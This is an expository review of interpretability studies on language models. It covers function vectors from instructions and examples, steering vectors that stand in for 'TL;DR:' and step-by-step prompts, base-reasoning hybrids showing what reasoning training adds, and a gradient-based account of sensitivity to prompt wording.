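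Function vectors made from instructions raised accuracy on prompts with no instruction from below 20% to above 50% in the best models. But the attention heads involved were mostly different from those used for examples. The 20 most important heads for instructions and the 20 most important for examples had seven in common in the 3-billion-weight models and four in the 8-billion-weight models. Both overlaps are far greater than chance, since two random sets of 20 from about 1,000 heads would share 0.4 on average.

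Adding both vectors usually worked better than adding one, which suggests that they carry different information. In some models, however, adding the same vector twice worked about as well, so part of the benefit came from the larger addition. Individual heads also had smaller effects for instructions, which suggests that instruction processing is spread more widely through the network.

These results don't rule out a common representation. Davidson and colleagues tested only one way of extracting a task. Where the two kinds of prompt used the same heads, the activity was more alike in later layers, so the routes might converge. The task-inference equation is compatible with the routes converging or staying separate.

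In OLMo 2, whose developers released versions from several stages of training, vectors from examples worked in every version. Vectors from instructions worked less well in the base model, but improved after instruction tuning and again after training on human preferences. A final stage of reinforcement learning made little difference.

Davidson and colleagues also took instruction vectors from tuned models and added them to the corresponding base models. In three base models, this brought accuracy close to that of the tuned model given the same vector. The base models could already do these tasks and mainly lacked a good way to recognise the request, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. The tasks were easy, though, so the result is weak evidence about harder skills.

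### Replacing "TL;DR:" with a vector

*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* derives steering vectors for "TL;DR:" by contrasting it with "Elaborate:". The researchers wrote 200 prompts, each containing a Reddit post and an instruction to write as its author. Half ended with "TL;DR:" and half with "Elaborate:". At every layer, they trained a classifier to distinguish the two kinds of prompt using the last token's activation, then extracted a steering vector from the classifier.

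They then gave the model posts ending in "Elaborate:" and added the vector at every layer and token. In one version, the strength was fixed. The team tried 20 values and kept the one that gave the best summaries on a few practice posts. In the other version, the strength depended on the activation:

h + (c · h + b) d

Each layer has its own list c and number b, which set the strength of the push. The researchers trained c and b on ten posts, each paired with its writer's own summary, without changing the model's weights.

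GPT-5 mini scored the results on 50 new posts. Summaries in the author's voice got full marks if they were short and accurate, and half marks if they were wordy. The table shows average scores out of 100.

| Model | "Elaborate:" | "TL;DR:" | "Elaborate:" with fixed steering | "Elaborate:" with adjusted steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 80 | 59 | 70 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 40 | 61 | 50 | 81 |
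| Llama-3.1-8B | 33 | 62 | 89 | 68 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 9 | 25 | 40 |

Steering improved on "Elaborate:" every time and often beat "TL;DR:" itself. But the adjusted version was trained on ten summaries of the kind the judge scored highly, and the team chose the fixed strength using the same judge, so these results don't show that the vector is a purer form of "TL;DR:".

The direction of the vector did matter. With fixed steering, the vector raised scores by 24 points on average over the four models, while random directions changed them by less than 4 points either way. With adjusted steering, the vector raised scores by 33 points, and random directions raised them by no more than 8.

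Fixed steering can produce a summary in the wrong voice. In one post, a 19-year-old man writes that he cannot trust his girlfriend, although she has given him no reason to doubt her. Without steering, Llama-3.1-70B wrote a long monologue about his fears. With fixed steering, it wrote a short summary that began "You're in a relationship with a girl who seems perfect", which scored zero because it was not in the author's voice. With adjusted steering, the summary began "I have trust issues" and got full marks.

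Steering can also interfere with other skills. Fixed steering towards step-by-step reasoning lowered the two larger Llama models' scores on "TL;DR:" prompts by 37 and 45 points.

The study shows that a change along a single direction at each layer can make a model summarise when the prompt asks it to elaborate. It doesn't establish that "TL;DR:" works through that direction. Researchers could test this by removing the direction while the model processes a prompt containing the phrase, then checking whether it still summarises. Both prompts asked for the author's voice, so the vector also cannot explain how GPT-2, a base model, responded to "TL;DR:" without that instruction.

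### Steering towards written reasoning

The same researchers tried to replace "Think step by step" with a vector on school maths problems from GSM8K. In one prompt, they asked for only the final answer and forbade any explanation. In the other, they told the model to act as a world-class maths student and think step by step. They extracted the vector from the difference between the two and added it to runs with the answer-only prompt. The table shows accuracy in per cent on 50 problems.

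| Model | Answer only | Step by step | Answer only with fixed steering | Answer only with adjusted steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32 | 90 | 30 | 88 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 34 | 92 | 78 | 96 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24 | 88 | 54 | 92 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 6 | 56 | 6 | 28 |

Adjusted steering nearly matched or beat the cue on the three larger models, but little of the gain came from the vector's specific direction. The vector raised accuracy by 52 points on average, while random directions raised it by about 50 and changing one number in each layer's activation raised it by 56.5. Once the software had learned from ten worked solutions when and how strongly to steer, almost any direction worked. These models probably had such a strong tendency to show their working that it took little to override the instruction not to.

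Fixed steering is better evidence for a direction specific to reasoning. It added 18 points on average with the real vector and at most 2 with the alternatives. But the whole gain came from the two larger Llama models.

### What reasoning training adds

If a base model can already reason, training might only teach it when to do so. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nine pairs of models, each a base model and a reasoning model trained from it.

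The researchers used each reasoning model's activations to sort the sentences in its chain of thought into 5 to 15 types, which correspond to operations such as checking a result or setting a smaller goal. For each type, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to write what the reasoning model would have written.

They then built a hybrid of the two models. The base model writes the text, while the reasoning model processes the same text alongside it. Where the two would choose different next tokens, the reasoning model's activations determine which type of step is due, and the software adds the vector for that type to the base model. The measure of success is how much of the gap between the two models the hybrid closes:

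share of gap closed = (hybrid's accuracy − base model's accuracy) ÷ (reasoning model's accuracy − base model's accuracy)

The clearest comparison uses one base model, Qwen2.5-32B, and three reasoning models that other teams trained from it in different ways. Accuracy is in per cent.

| Training of the reasoning model | Base, GSM8K | Hybrid, GSM8K | Reasoning model, GSM8K | Gap closed, GSM8K | Gap closed, harder maths (MATH500) |
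|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 69.5 | 95.5 | 97.2 | 94% | 60% |
| Imitating DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 69.4 | 78.4 | 97.6 | 32% | 15% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 69.7 | 77.9 | 97.9 | 29% | 14% |

Over three maths tests, the hybrids closed an average of 76% of the gap for the four models trained only by reinforcement learning. For the four trained by imitation, the average was about 8%. (The paper gives 11%, which matches the average for only two of the three tests.)

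For the models trained by reinforcement learning, the software steered only about 5% to 12% of tokens, too few to determine the answers. The gains also depended on the choice of vector. When the software picked a type of step at random, the share of the gap closed fell from about 77% to between 20% and 28% in two of these pairs. With random directions in place of the vectors, the hybrid did worse than the base model.

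Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use operations it already has. This agrees with Wang and Zhou, who found correct written reasoning among base models' less probable responses. But in the hybrid, a trained reasoning model chose both when to take each step and what type of step to take. Knowing what to do next is a large part of solving a maths problem, so saying that training mainly teaches "when" may understate what it adds.

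The study's main evidence that training can also add skill comes from the models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning, which may include operations that the base model lacks. Hybrids with larger base models closed more of the gap, as one would expect if larger models had already learned more of those operations in pretraining. But Venhoff and colleagues concede that their vectors may have failed to capture some skills that the base models had.

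Reinforcement learning may add skill too. On the harder maths tests, the hybrids for the two largest models left 40% to 51% of the gap open. The remaining gap could reflect new skill or a limit of the method. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx found that maths scores kept rising with more fine-tuning examples, which also suggests that training does more than unlock existing skills.

### Why equivalent wordings have different effects

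Two prompts with the same meaning can produce different activations. Aissi and colleagues found that prompts cluster inside a model by shared words more than by meaning. A paraphrase that shares few words with the original may therefore put the model in a rather different internal state before it answers.

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a mathematical account of what happens next. They use a Taylor expansion, which approximates a complicated function near one point by a straight line. Let h₀ and h₁ be the activations for two wordings, and let Δh be the difference between them. The change in the log-probability of the right next token is roughly

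log P(token | h₁) − log P(token | h₀) ≈ ∇ log P(token | h₀) · Δh

As in AutoPrompt's search, ∇ is the gradient, here for small changes to h₀. The size of the change then has an approximate upper limit:

|change in log-probability| ≤ length of the gradient × length of Δh

In a hypothetical case where the gradient has length 0.1 and Δh has length 5, the log-probability can change by up to 0.5. A correct answer with a probability of 0.40 could fall to 0.24, rise to 0.66, or stay at 0.40 if Δh points in a direction that doesn't affect this answer.

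Liu and Chu measured both lengths in 11 small models, using 12 templates that asked the same questions in different ways. In Llama-3.2-3B, the distance between equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the last ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to stop the limit from rising. Most layers of an image classifier, by contrast, brought pictures of the same kind of object closer together. Liu and Chu argue that language models are sensitive to wording because they spread equivalent prompts apart.

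The comparison is weaker than it looks because the distances were measured differently. The image classifier's activations were all scaled to the same length first. The language model's evidently were not, since a distance of 70 would be impossible with that scaling. Activations in language models usually get longer in later layers, so the activations for two prompts could move farther apart while still pointing in much the same direction.

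The kinds of edit that changed activations most are consistent with Aissi and colleagues' finding. In Qwen1.5-4B, typing errors had the largest effect, followed by changes to spacing, punctuation and capitals, while replacing up to three words with synonyms had the smallest. A typing error often splits a familiar word into unusual tokens, whereas a few synonyms leave most of the tokens unchanged. Rearranging the tokens in a template also changed activations more than replacing one with a synonym.

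Within each family of models, those with a higher average limit tended to be more sensitive to wording. When Liu and Chu steered the activations for two wordings to be identical at a chosen layer, sensitivity fell. This is evidence that the distance between activations contributes to sensitivity, though making two runs more alike internally should make their outputs more alike anyway.

The formula explains how a small edit can matter, but it doesn't predict which wording will do better, because it limits the size of a change without giving its direction. The change may also be small even when the limit is high. The straight-line approximation is reliable only for small differences, and 70 may not be small. Whether the model's answer changes also depends on how close the other candidates are.

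The account also doesn't explain why training leads a model to give equivalent prompts different activations. Part of the reason may be that a model needs to track wording to predict text. A formal request and a slangy one can mean the same thing, but people tend to continue them differently. A model that gave both the same activation would be less sensitive to wording but worse at predicting what comes next.
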